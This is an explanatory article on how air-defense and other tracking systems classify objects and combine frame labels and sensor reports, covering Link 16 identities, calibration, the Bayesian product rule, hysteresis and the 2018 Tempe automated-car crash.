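# Showing how machine classifications of a tracked object change over time and across sensors

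## Tracks, classifications and the sensors behind them

An air-defense system combines radars, cameras and radio receivers, and keeps a running record, called a track, of each object they detect. Software assigns the track a class, such as airliner, fighter, drone or cruise missile. Operators use the class, with other evidence, to work out who the object belongs to and whether it is dangerous. The class can change from one camera frame to the next, and two sensors can yield different classes for the same object. The operator's screen usually has room for only the latest class. Misidentifying an object can kill people, as in 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter.

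### From echo to symbol

Suppose an airliner climbs out of a coastal airport while a warship lies 100 km offshore. The ship's radar sends out a pulse and receives an echo. That echo is a detection, which is one sensor's report that something is there at one moment. It gives a range and a bearing, each with some random error, but does not identify the aircraft. At 100 km, a bearing error of 0.2 degrees puts the measured position about 350 metres to one side of the true one.

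Four seconds later the antenna comes round again and produces another detection. The airliner, flying at 250 metres a second, has moved a kilometre. Tracking software predicts the aircraft's new position from the earlier detections, allows a margin for measurement error and turns, and accepts a detection that falls inside the margin. This decision is called association. It is nearly trivial with one aircraft in an empty sky. When two aircraft pass within a few hundred metres of each other, either detection could belong to either track, and the software can swap them. The system then applies what it had inferred about one aircraft to the other, so a track's class can become wrong, or appear to change, even though no classifier made a mistake.

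*Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme for merging radar reports with those of signals receivers, using features as well as position for association. For instance, large ships carry different transmitters from small ones and have different speed limits.

Once the software has linked enough detections, it opens a track and gives it a number. Other units learn of the track over a data link, a radio network that carries tracks in fixed message formats. The most important data link here is Link 16, which over 60 countries have adopted or are adopting, according to MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024). A Link 16 track number has five characters. Each track also has a "track quality" from 0 to 15, which grades the accuracy of its position, not confidence in its classification, so a track of quality 15 can have an entirely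 wrong class. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US handbook that uses an older name for Link 16, defines 15 as accuracy better than 50 feet and 0 as a track that does not come from a real-time sensor.

Sharing tracks creates a second round of association. Two ships may track the same airliner under different numbers, or a fighter may report a target that its controlling ship must compare with the tracks it already has. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) describes separate Link 16 messages for these cases. A correlation message keeps one number and drops the other. Anyone who later asks about the dropped number is asking about a track that no longer exists, even though the aircraft is still flying. An association message records that two numbers refer to one object,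 a link that operators or software can later cancel.

Classification runs alongside this process. A classifier is a program that sorts objects into a fixed list of categories. It produces a frame label from a single image or radar look, and further software combines many frame labels into one track class, by rules that differ between systems. An operator or an automatic procedure assigns the identity. The result appears as a symbol in the combat information center, where operators watch tracks and the captain decides whether to fire. Taghavi and colleagues place classification and identification in the last processing block before the operator, so the operator cannot see anything that an earlier block discarded unless the designers kept a way to retrieve it.

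### Class, identity and threat

Class is what the object is, identity is whose it is, and a threat rating is an estimate of how dangerous it is to a particular ship or place at that moment. Knowing one of these is not enough to determine the others. More than twenty air forces have flown the F-16, so correctly classifying an aircraft as an F-16 does not establish whose it is. A fighter known to be an enemy's poses little immediate danger if it is 300 km away and heading home, while a small drone of unknown ownership may be very dangerous if it is flying straight at the ship.

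Link 16 describes a track in separate fields. A sample report from the Air Land Sea Application Center lists an aircraft's environment (air), identity (friend), platform (fighter), activity (combat air patrol), specific type (FA-18) and nationality (Canada). A separate message carries warnings of a threat to a particular friendly unit.

The identity field has a short list of permitted values. *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide* (Davidson and Wetzel, 2007) reproduces definitions of six of them from the Link 16 message standard. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), an edition since superseded, lists the same six with definitions from a NATO agreement. Both documents also include "pending", which the Department of Defense treats as a valid condition but not an identity.

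| Identity | Meaning | Symbol color |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification | Yellow |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but could not identify it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behavior or origin suggest a friend | Blue |
| Friend | Belongs to a declared friendly nation | Blue |
| Neutral | Evidence indicates that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
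| Suspect | Potentially hostile, from its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Red |
| Hostile | Belongs to an opposing party and contributes to the threat | Red |

The suspect category was called "unknown, assumed enemy" on older links. NATO also uses the term zombie for a suspect air track that follows air traffic control rules or a recognized traffic pattern, as an airliner would.

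In practice, people conflate the three ideas. Davidson and Wetzel define identity as the threat an object poses, and Taghavi and colleagues use "threat category" for the choice between friend and foe. The ideas are easy to confuse because the definition of "hostile" refers to a threat, though NATO's version adds that a hostile designation does not necessarily imply clearance to engage.

Commercial aircraft are an example of how the merging affects a display. According to Davidson and Wetzel, local identification rules determine whether an airliner appears as an assumed friend or as unknown, so the same class can have either identity. They recommend a purple fill for airliners because tests showed that purple helped operators tell commercial from military aircraft. The Department of Defense later allowed purple for civilian tracks generally, but not for suspect or hostile ones, which must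 stay red. If an operator changes a purple airliner from unknown to suspect, its symbol therefore turns red, even if its class has not changed. Only the small icon inside the symbol, or a text tag if the operator has turned one on, still shows the class.

### What each sensor measures

A radar measures an object's range and bearing, and many radars also measure its height and closing speed. Radar works at night and over long distances. Its measurements show where an object is and how it is moving, but the object's class has to be inferred from them. For example, a steady speed of 250 metres a second at 10 km altitude rules out a small quadcopter but fits both an airliner and a bomber.

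An electro-optical camera records visible or infrared light as a grid of pixels. The shape of an object in the image is good evidence of its class, and legible markings are evidence of its identity. Weather and distance limit how much detail the camera can record. If each pixel covers a tenth of a milliradian, or 10 cm at a distance of 1 km, a 35-metre airliner seen side-on spans about 17 pixels at 20 km and three or four at 100 km. A classifier will still produce a label from four pixels unless it is designed to abstain. A single camera also measures direction but not distance, which makes its reports harder to associate with a radar track.

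A signals receiver is passive, so it picks up only what the object itself transmits. Taghavi and colleagues list the measurements as the interval between pulses and each pulse's frequency, width and amplitude. Software compares these with a library of known transmitters and proposes a type of radar, then the kinds of aircraft or ship that carry it. This can be very specific evidence of class, but several platforms may carry the same radar, and the receiver can't measure an aircraft that transmits nothing.

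IFF, short for identification friend or foe, is a radio challenge that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers with a code. It provides far more evidence about identity than about class. A correct encrypted military reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because it could also come from a friend with a broken transponder or a civilian aircraft without a working one. An unencrypted civil code helps match an aircraft to a flight plan, but any aircraft with a transponder can send one.

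So the four sensors mostly provide different kinds of information. A camera label of "airliner" is compatible with an absent IFF reply, but counting sensors for and against "hostile" would treat the two as contradictory.

### Confidence and calibration

Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label, a number between 0 and 1. For one image of the airliner the output might be airliner 0.80, military transport 0.15, drone 0.05. It is tempting to read 0.80 as an 80 percent chance of being right, and that reading is correct only if the classifier is calibrated. Calibration means that, among all the labels with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* are correct:

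P(label correct | score = *p*) = *p*, for every value of *p*.

To check this, testers need many objects whose true class they know. If a classifier gives 1,000 labels a score of 0.9, it is calibrated at that score if 900 are right and overconfident by 0.2 if 700 are right. A single case can't show whether the classifier is calibrated, because even a calibrated one would be expected to get one in ten labels wrong at a score of 0.9.

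A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. If 95 percent of the traffic is airliners, a program that labels every object "airliner, 0.95" is perfectly calibrated but will never identify a missile.

It also depends on the mix of objects. I think this is the more serious problem for air defense, because the objects that matter most are rare.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 percent of cruise missiles correctly and mislabels 1 percent of everything else as a cruise missile. On a test set that is half missiles, 99 percent of its "cruise missile" labels are right, so a score of 0.99 is calibrated. If it then runs on 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are missiles, it labels 90 missiles and 999 other objects as cruise missiles. Although the screen still shows a score of 0.99, only about 8 percent of those labels are right.

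### What the symbol leaves out

The standard symbol is small, 24 by 24 pixels by default in the guide by Davidson and Wetzel. The shape of its frame shows the object's identity and whether it is in the air, on the sea or below it. The fill color repeats the identity, and the icon in the middle shows the class. The symbol shows only the current values, so when the identity changes, a new frame and color replace the old ones. The recommended default settings hide track history and text tags, including the track number and IFF codes. On most displays, track history is a trail of past positions, so turning it on would not show past identities.

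It is reasonable to keep symbols this simple, because an operator may have a crowded screen and little time. The Department of Defense justifies graphical symbols by saying that people understand them faster than text alone. Every addition to one symbol also adds clutter around its neighbors.

As a result, very different situations look identical. A track that has been hostile for ten minutes on the evidence of three sensors gets the same red frame as one that became hostile five seconds ago because of a single label. "Unknown" can likewise cover a track with almost no evidence and a track with plenty of conflicting evidence. A display could log some of the missing information, because Link 16 has a message for reporting changes of identity and conflicts over it.

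A track's history can also be evidence of its identity. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, points out that long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from takeoff. An aircraft that left an enemy airfield an hour ago is probably an enemy aircraft, whatever its current speed and heading suggest. The official definitions of assumed friend, suspect and hostile all refer to origin or behavior, which an operator can judge only over time. Designers must decide what to show the operator about how a track got its class and identity, and how much clutter and delay to accept in return.

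## Combining flickering frame labels into one class for a track

The class beside a track symbol usually summarizes many frame labels. A camera running at 30 frames a second gives a classifier 300 images of an object in ten seconds, and often some of the labels conflict. Software combines them into one class for the track. The common rules are a majority vote, a running average, a Bayesian product and hysteresis, which requires stronger evidence to change a label than to keep it. These rules can produce different classes and very different levels of confidence from the same frames.

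Most published tests of these rules involve road signs, animals or traffic. The arithmetic applies to aircraft too, but the measured gains may not, because a distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels for most of its track.

### Why frame labels flicker

A frame label is normally the class with the highest score. If a classifier gives "drone" 0.51 and "bird" 0.49, a tiny change in the image can switch the label to "bird".

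Detections flicker for a similar reason. A detector reports an object only when the object's score passes a threshold, so an object that scores close to the threshold can appear in one frame and vanish in the next. *COVTrack++* (2026), which describes a system for following many kinds of object through video, shows this happening between frames that look almost identical. The gaps break one object's path into several tracks, and each new track starts without the labels the old one had collected. The paper proposes keeping a low-scoring detection if it fits a track that already has high-scoring ones.

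Larger changes in the image have more obvious causes, such as distance. If each camera pixel covers a tenth of a milliradian, a half-metre drone spans five pixels at 1 km but only two or three at 2 km, so a bird and a drone can produce nearly the same image. The viewing angle also affects which features are visible. *BMCTrack-d* (2026) describes software that tells pigs apart by marks on their backs, which a camera at the side of the pen can record only in some body positions. Similarly, a turning aircraft shows the camera its wings, then its nose, then its tail.

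*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) lists further causes of flickering labels for a camera in a moving car, including motion blur, oncoming headlights and vehicles that partly hide a road sign. The detector can also place its box around the sign slightly differently in each frame, which changes the part of the image the classifier receives.

These effects make single-frame accuracy lower in use than in many published tests. Mishra and colleagues ran three sign-recognition models on selected images, which excluded frames with severe glare or blur, and then on every frame of the recordings the images came from. One model correctly labeled 90 percent of signs in the images and 73 percent in the video, and another fell from 88 to 69 percent.

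Some flickering labels still indicate a broader class. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) shows a rabbit that a classifier labeled a swan and a cat in some frames, and a deer whose label moved between roe deer, fallow deer, red deer and horse. The rabbit's labels have little in common, but most of the deer's labels are types of deer, so the coarser class "deer" would have been much steadier. Likewise, an aircraft whose label alternates between "airliner" and "military transport" is probably a large aircraft, even if the software can't determine which kind.

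### Majority vote

The simplest rule counts labels. If *yᵢ* is the label in frame *i*, the track class is the class *c* with the largest count:

track class = the *c* that maximizes Σᵢ 1[*yᵢ* = *c*],

where 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rule is old but still in use. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) applies it to all the frames of an apple on a conveyor belt, while *BMCTrack-d* counts only the last *n* frames.

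Voting works well when errors are independent and the classifier is right more often than not. Suppose there are two classes and each label has a 70 percent chance of being right. A vote over five independent labels is right 84 percent of the time, and a vote over 15 is right 95 percent of the time. But if a difficult viewing angle cuts the accuracy of each label to 40 percent, a vote over five is right only 32 percent of the time, because voting favors the classifier's most frequent answer, right or wrong.

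The winning label does not show how close the vote was, so "drone" by 16 votes to 14 looks the same as "drone" by 30 to 0. Voting also ignores the classifier's scores, so it can miss a class that consistently comes second. For example, if the scores are bird 0.5, drone 0.4 and balloon 0.1 in one frame, and balloon 0.5, drone 0.4 and bird 0.1 in the next, "drone" gets no votes even though it has the highest average score (0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others).

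Delay depends on the length of the window. *BMCTrack-d* does not start voting until *n* frames have accumulated, and after a real change the new label needs a majority of the window. A vote over the whole track takes longer to change the class as the track gets older. After 300 "bird" labels, it takes 301 "drone" labels to change the class, which is another ten seconds of video.

### Running average

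A running average uses the scores themselves and can give recent frames more influence. If *s* is the track's current score for a class and *p* is the score in the new frame, then

new *s* = (1 − *K*) × old *s* + *K* × *p*.

The number *K*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new frame. The weight on everything before it, 1 − *K*, is the forgetting factor. With *K* = 0.1, each frame loses a tenth of its remaining influence each time a new one arrives, so after 22 more frames it has about a tenth of its original influence.

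This smooths out isolated errors, at the price of delay. Suppose a track's score for "drone" has reached 0.9, and every new frame then gives "drone" only 0.1. After *n* such frames the average is

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

It is 0.53 after six frames and 0.48 after seven, so the track class changes on the seventh frame. On 30-frame-a-second video, the change takes about a quarter of a second. On a radar that scans once every four seconds, it takes 28 seconds, during which an airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 7 km.

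In *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software*, Malmström, Kullberg and colleagues (2023) shrink the weight as the track ages. They set *K* = 1/(*t* + 1) at frame *t*, so the result is a plain average of all the frames and the starting estimate. They reason that an object in view for a long time is unlikely to change its class. They tested the method on 20 sequences of camera images of Swedish bears, lynx, wolves and wolverines. Each sequence had two correct classifications followed by one that the researchers had altered to be wrong. The track counted as lost if its most likely class changed or its top score fell below 0.4. The software lost 2 of the 20 tracks when it used the average and all 20 when it used only the latest frame.

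The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers put an error in the last frame of every sequence, so a method that uses only that frame was bound to fail. The test also had no cases where the new label was right and the old ones were wrong. Such cases can arise when a mistaken association moves a track to a neighboring aircraft, and a long memory then delays the change of label. If the old class has scored 0.9 for 100 frames, a plain average needs about 100 frames at 0.1 to fall to 0.5.

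Averaging also gives nearly the same result when every frame is uncertain as when the frames strongly disagree. Thirty frames that all score 0.5 and thirty that alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 both leave the average near 0.5. In the alternating case, with *K* = 0.1, the average ends up alternating between about 0.52 and 0.48, so the track class will change with every frame if the software displays whichever class is ahead.

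### The Bayesian product rule

Voting and averaging don't calculate the probability that a track belongs to a class. Bayes' rule does, if its assumptions hold. It starts with the probability of each class before any frames arrive, known as the prior, and multiplies it by how likely each frame would be if the object belonged to that class:

P(*c* | frames 1 to *n*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(frame 1 | *c*) × ... × P(frame *n* | *c*).

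The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the software scales the results so that the class probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, odds are easier to work with. If the prior odds are even and the scores are calibrated for an even mix of the two classes, each frame with a score of *p* for "drone" multiplies the odds of a drone by *p*/(1 − *p*).

Now take thirty frames that each give "drone" 0.6 and "bird" 0.4. Each frame multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds after all thirty are

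1.5³⁰ ≈ 192,000 to 1,

and the probability of a drone is above 99.999 percent. A running average of the same frames stays at about 0.6. Multiplication turns thirty weak hints into near certainty, which would be right if the frames were thirty separate pieces of evidence.

*Efficient Online Transfer Learning for 3D Object Classification in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used this odds form to train a classifier for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A camera-based detector labeled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and tracking software attached those labels to the same objects in the lidar data. The system multiplied a track's odds over frames and detectors, and used the track for training if the resulting probability passed 0.7. Two camera detections at 0.6 give 0.69 and fall just short, while three give 0.77 and pass. If the three came from nearly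 identical images, the track would still pass, even though the evidence would be little more than a single detection at 0.6.

Multiplying frame scores can also count the prior more than once. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which one object in ten was a drone, so it gives "drone" a score of 0.1 when a frame has no useful detail. Multiplying the odds from three such frames puts the odds of a drone at 1 to 729, although the frames contain no evidence and the probability should still be 10 percent. The correct calculation divides each frame's odds by the training odds, multiplies the results, and applies the real prior once. Repeating the prior works against rare classes, which in air defense may include the cruise missile. Muthivhi and colleagues, who multiply the scores directly, warn that accumulation can reinforce a classifier's biases, particularly against rare species.

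The product rule also assumes that the object stays the same. After 15 frames at 0.9, the odds that the object is a drone are about 200 trillion to 1. If the track then jumps to a bird and every frame scores 0.1, it takes another 15 frames to bring the odds back to even. Designers can prevent this by allowing for a small chance, before each frame, that the object has changed. With a chance of 1 percent, the probability of a drone can't exceed 99 percent before a new frame arrives, and three frames at 0.1 are enough to change the class.

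### How many independent looks?

The thirty frames count as thirty pieces of evidence only if they are independent given the true class. For an object that really is a drone, this means that misclassifying frame 7 would not change the probability of misclassifying frame 8. At 30 frames a second, the frames are not independent. A drone 1 km away looks nearly the same a thirtieth of a second later, so whatever caused the error in one frame will usually cause it again in the next.

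If the thirty frames amount to only *m* independent looks, the odds in the example are 1.5ᵐ:

| Independent looks in thirty frames | Odds of a drone | Probability of a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 30 | 192,000 to 1 | 99.9995% |

An operator might well fire at 99.9995 percent and wait at 77 percent. Both percentages come from the same frames and scores, and both accompany the label "drone". They differ only because of an assumption about dependence that the operator normally cannot inspect.

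A label can be right while its probability is badly wrong, so measuring accuracy is a poor way to check whether the probability can be trusted. Muthivhi and colleagues provide good evidence that combining frames improves labels, but their study is limited in what it can show about the probabilities. They used three collections of animal videos to simulate a motion-triggered wildlife camera that took four frames one second apart and then paused for ten seconds. Software found the animals, a classifier scored each frame separately, and seven tracking methods linked the frames. The researchers then multiplied the scores along each track, explicitly assuming that the frames were independent given the species.

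All seven trackers improved accuracy on all three collections. These are the best results for each:

| Collection | Single frames | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack (58 videos) | 45.2% | 51.4% |
| MammAlps (Swiss National Park) | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| SA-FARI (four continents) | 22.3% | 24.3% |

A weighted F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and counts common species more heavily, rose by 5.1, 3.1 and 2.0 points. Multiplying scores usually beat majority voting over the same tracks. On AnimalTrack, the best tracker reached 51.4 percent accuracy with multiplication, compared with 48.8 percent with voting. On SA-FARI, however, the same tracker had a slightly better weighted F1 score with voting.

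Frames one second apart are probably less alike than consecutive video frames, and with only four of them, wrongly assuming independence can't inflate the odds very far. Neither protection applies when a camera films an aircraft continuously for a minute. The study also did not measure flicker. Muthivhi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting how often a label changes.

Dependence between frames can also change the label when some frames are more repetitive than others. Suppose a drone flies straight at the camera for 20 nearly identical frames, each scoring 0.6 for "bird", and then turns, producing five distinct views that each score 0.8 for "drone". Multiplying the scores from all 25 frames gives a 24 percent probability that the object is a drone. Counting the 20 repetitive frames as one frame raises that probability to 99.9 percent.

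*Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (Li and Guivant, 2020) describes a system for robots that tracks each object in lidar data and reclassifies an uncertain one only when it has a sufficiently new view. A near copy of an earlier view multiplies the probability by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The test for a new view is crude, since it relies on the object's shape and the change in the number of laser points falling on it. The best threshold for that change was 16 percent for pedestrians and 22 percent for cyclists. On average, the system combined about ten views of each object.

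The researchers tested it on recordings of street traffic, using a classifier they had deliberately undertrained so that tracking would have errors to correct. The table gives average precision, which falls with both false alarms and misses.

| | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 92.2% | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| Perfect association | 97.4% | 96.8% | 79.3% |
| No tracking, second experiment | 92.0% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
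| Real tracking software | 93.8% | 91.2% | 73.0% |

The gains were largest where the classifier was weakest, and they shrank when the software had to do its own association. The real tracker often lost objects and started again, so its unbroken stretches averaged only five to ten frames. With perfect association, tracks averaged between 27 and 62 frames, depending on the recording. Each break discards accumulated evidence, so better association may help as much as a better combining rule.

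This approach has two weaknesses for air defense. Once the probability for a class is high enough, the system fixes that class and stops classifying, so a track that later jumps to another object keeps the old class. Also, a new view is not necessarily independent evidence, because a classifier that was never trained on images of a certain drone may mislabel it from every angle.

Another approach is to correct the track's final probability instead of selecting frames. This requires measuring calibration for whole sequences, which is less common than measuring it for single images. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2024), in *Being confident in confidence scores*, wrote that little was known about the calibration of the models that ecologists use on wildlife camera images. *EV9V* (2026) measures calibration for models that sort heart-ultrasound videos into nine standard views. The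 paper's own model was underconfident: it gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.90 and was right 94 percent of the time. The two most accurate rival models were overconfident, with average probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 and accuracy of about 94 percent.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of the scores by a constant, *T*, and converts the results back into scores that add up to 1. Researchers choose *T* using one set of examples and apply it unchanged to another. A value above 1 lowers a model's confidence without changing its labels. After temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points for the three models in *EV9V*.

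In the thirty-frame example, *T* = 10 gives the right correction because it reduces odds of 1.5³⁰ to 1.5³. But a single value of *T* corrects for the average amount of repetition, which varies between objects. A hovering drone might give three independent looks in thirty frames and a tumbling one fifteen, so the same *T* would be about right for the hovering drone and leave the tumbling one underconfident. Setting *T* would also require new test data if the mix of objects changed.

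### Hysteresis

Hysteresis makes the displayed class harder to change without altering the scores. For example, software might switch a track from "bird" to "drone" only when the running average for "drone" rises above 0.7, and switch it back only when the average falls below 0.3. A score that wobbles between 0.48 and 0.52 does not change the displayed class.

Mishra and colleagues use a more elaborate version for road signs. Their software remembers the labels and scores from the last five frames that it classified. It locks a label once that label has appeared at least *τ* times among the five with an average score above *δ*. To replace a locked label, a new one must also appear at least *τ* times, and its average score must beat the old label's by a margin, *Δ*:

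average score of new label > average score of locked label + *Δ*.

In this design, any real class can replace a locked "unknown" label with one fewer appearance, and "unknown" results do not count against a real class once it has locked. This makes sense for a speed-limit sign passing behind a truck, but in air defense it could leave "airliner" on the screen long after the camera has lost any useful view of the aircraft.

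Hysteresis raised accuracy from 64.8 to 75.3 percent in the researchers' own system. When they added it to a rival model, YOLO-TS, together with their tracker and filtering rules, precision (the share of the model's labels that were correct) rose from 58.6 to 67.5 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9 to 67.0 percent. Hysteresis may not have caused the fall, because the added filter relabeled 13 percent of the model's detections as unknown and the tracker dropped another 7 percent. The result still suggests that designers should test a combining rule with the detector and tracker that will feed it.

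Mishra and colleagues also measure the flip rate, the share of consecutive frames in which the label for the same sign changes. They point out that a system that gave the same wrong label in every frame would have a perfect flip rate of zero. Stability alone is therefore a poor goal. It is still tempting, because operators and buyers see flicker immediately but may not notice a steady error.

Hysteresis adds to the delay of whatever it smooths. In the earlier example, the running average fell from 0.9 to below 0.5 in seven frames, but it takes 14 frames to fall below 0.3. With a radar look every four seconds, 14 frames take 56 seconds, during which a target moving at 250 metres a second travels 14 km. A margin like *Δ* can also temporarily block a change. If the locked label's remaining frames average 0.92 and the margin is 0.1, no new label can qualify until those frames leave the window,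 because it would have to reach 1.02 and scores cannot exceed 1.

With hysteresis, the displayed class depends on a track's earlier average scores as well as its current one. Two tracks can both have an average of 0.5 for "drone" while one is displayed as "drone" and the other as "bird", because the first fell to 0.5 and the second rose to it.

The table shows the results of all four rules on three imaginary tracks of thirty frames each. The running average starts at 0.5 with *K* = 0.1, and hysteresis uses that average with the limits of 0.7 and 0.3.

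| Scores for "drone" | Majority vote | Running average at the end | Product rule | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every frame | Drone, 30–0 | 0.60 | 99.9995% | No class |
| 0.9 for 15 frames, then 0.1 for 15 | Tie | 0.25 | 50% | Drone from frame 7, bird from frame 28 |
| Alternating 0.9 and 0.1 | Tie | 0.48 | 50% | No class |

The middle track probably deserves an operator's attention, since a lasting change halfway through could mean that the software has started following a different object. Voting and multiplication give it the same result as the track that flickers, because they ignore the order of the frames. The running average and hysteresis end up with the class that the later frames support, but hysteresis displays "drone" for 12 frames after the change. The change might itself be evidence about the object, but software that keeps only the combined result can't take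 it into account.

### The 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's classifications in its 2019 report HAR-19/03. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

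| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
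| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar supplied the label at 5.6 seconds and the lidar supplied the rest. "Other" meant an unknown object.

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The changing labels did harm because each time the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. A single position gives no direction or speed, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking toward the car's lane, whatever class the software assigned her.

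A steadier label might not have saved her. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to use some tracking history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Hysteresis could have prolonged that mistake. A majority vote could not have produced "pedestrian" either, because that label never won in any frame. The NTSB's timeline lists only the winning labels, so it does not show whether "pedestrian" was a close second that averaging the scores could have recovered. The software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

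The more basic fix is to keep an object's motion record separate from its class. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber made this change after the crash, so that the software used all previous locations even when the class changed. Uber then ran the crash data through a newer version and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That version contained many other changes, so the rerun does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the motion record.

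The reclassification was only part of the cause of the crash. The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to then delay braking for a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations simulated by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, so the crash is not a test of whether showing her the changing labels would have helped.

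## When a camera, a radar and a signals receiver disagree about one object

A second sensor can expose an error that a camera repeats in every frame, but it can also assign the object a different class. Suppose a ship's camera labels a track "airliner" while its signals receiver matches the object's transmissions to a military radar. Software can merge these reports by a fixed order of precedence, by Bayesian probability, or by Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some belief uncommitted. These methods can give very different answers, and sometimes the reports should not be merged at all.

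### Why the reports differ

Strictly, two reports disagree if they concern the same object at the same time and answer the same question, but no possible answer makes both reports likely. Many apparent disagreements do not meet all of these conditions. When all are met, at least one report is wrong, either through error or because the object is deceiving a sensor.

The camera's airliner label and the receiver's identification of a military radar could both be right. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, so a camera classifier might well label it an airliner while a signals receiver recognizes its search radar. The camera's label describes the aircraft's shape, the receiver's describes its equipment, and "patrol aircraft" fits both. Here the operator should look for a class consistent with both reports, because picking the more reliable sensor would discard good evidence.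 Taghavi and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which one signals receiver reports a ship's speed and another reports its threat category. Software can't convert either report into the other, so it needs another classifier that accepts both.

The reports may also concern different objects. If the receiver's bearing is accurate to within one degree, a transmission from 100 km away could come from anywhere in a strip 3.5 km wide. A fighter flying 30 km behind the airliner on the same bearing would be in that strip, and the software might attach the fighter's radar to the airliner's track. No rule for combining the reports can fix this, because the receiver's report doesn't belong on that track. The operator needs to undo the association, for example by getting a bearing to the transmitter from a second ship, since the two bearings would cross at the fighter's position.

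Crossing tracks create the same problem. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) considers an enemy track and a civilian track that pass so close together that nobody can tell afterwards which is which. Farrell's method gives both tracks the same mixed estimate until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows that one is civilian, the other must be the enemy, unless a third aircraft was close enough to be confused with them.

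The sensors may also disagree because one report is old. Suppose the camera labeled the track ten minutes ago, before cloud blocked its view. An aircraft's class does not change in flight, so the label is still good evidence if the software has tracked the aircraft without a gap since then and no other aircraft has passed close to it. A ten-minute-old report that the aircraft's radar was off would be nearly useless, because the crew can switch the radar on at any time. The operator should check when the sensor made the report and what has happened to the track since, and ask for a new look if necessary.

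If both reports are current and about the same object, one sensor may be wrong. The camera may have had only four pixels to classify, or the signals receiver may have picked up a civil weather radar whose pulses are very like those of a military one. It makes sense to weigh each report by how often that sensor is wrong in such conditions, and to try to get a better view.

Deception calls for a different response, because the disagreement is evidence about the object. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a maritime case from work at Airbus. Ships broadcast their name, type and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a crew can easily falsify the message. The Airbus software compares each broadcast with stored records and alerts the operator to a large discrepancy. The operator can then exclude the broadcast or declare the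 ship a spoofing target, which changes the probabilities the software uses for it.

A false broadcast is a reason for suspicion, which would be lost if the broadcast were simply excluded, but a badly configured transponder can also send false data. Suppose 1 percent of honest ships and 50 percent of hostile ones broadcast the wrong ship type. Broadcasting the wrong type then multiplies the odds that a ship is hostile by 50. If only one ship in 1,000 is hostile, a ship that broadcasts the wrong type still has just under a 5 percent chance of being hostile.

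### Fixed precedence rules

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to decide in advance which sensor takes precedence. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) gives an example from air defense, a rule that allows engagement only if visual identification or radar recognition of the aircraft type indicates a hostile aircraft, and neither IFF nor the command network indicates a friend. An operator can memorize this rule, apply it in seconds and explain it afterwards. It also doesn't require anyone to know the sensors' error rates.

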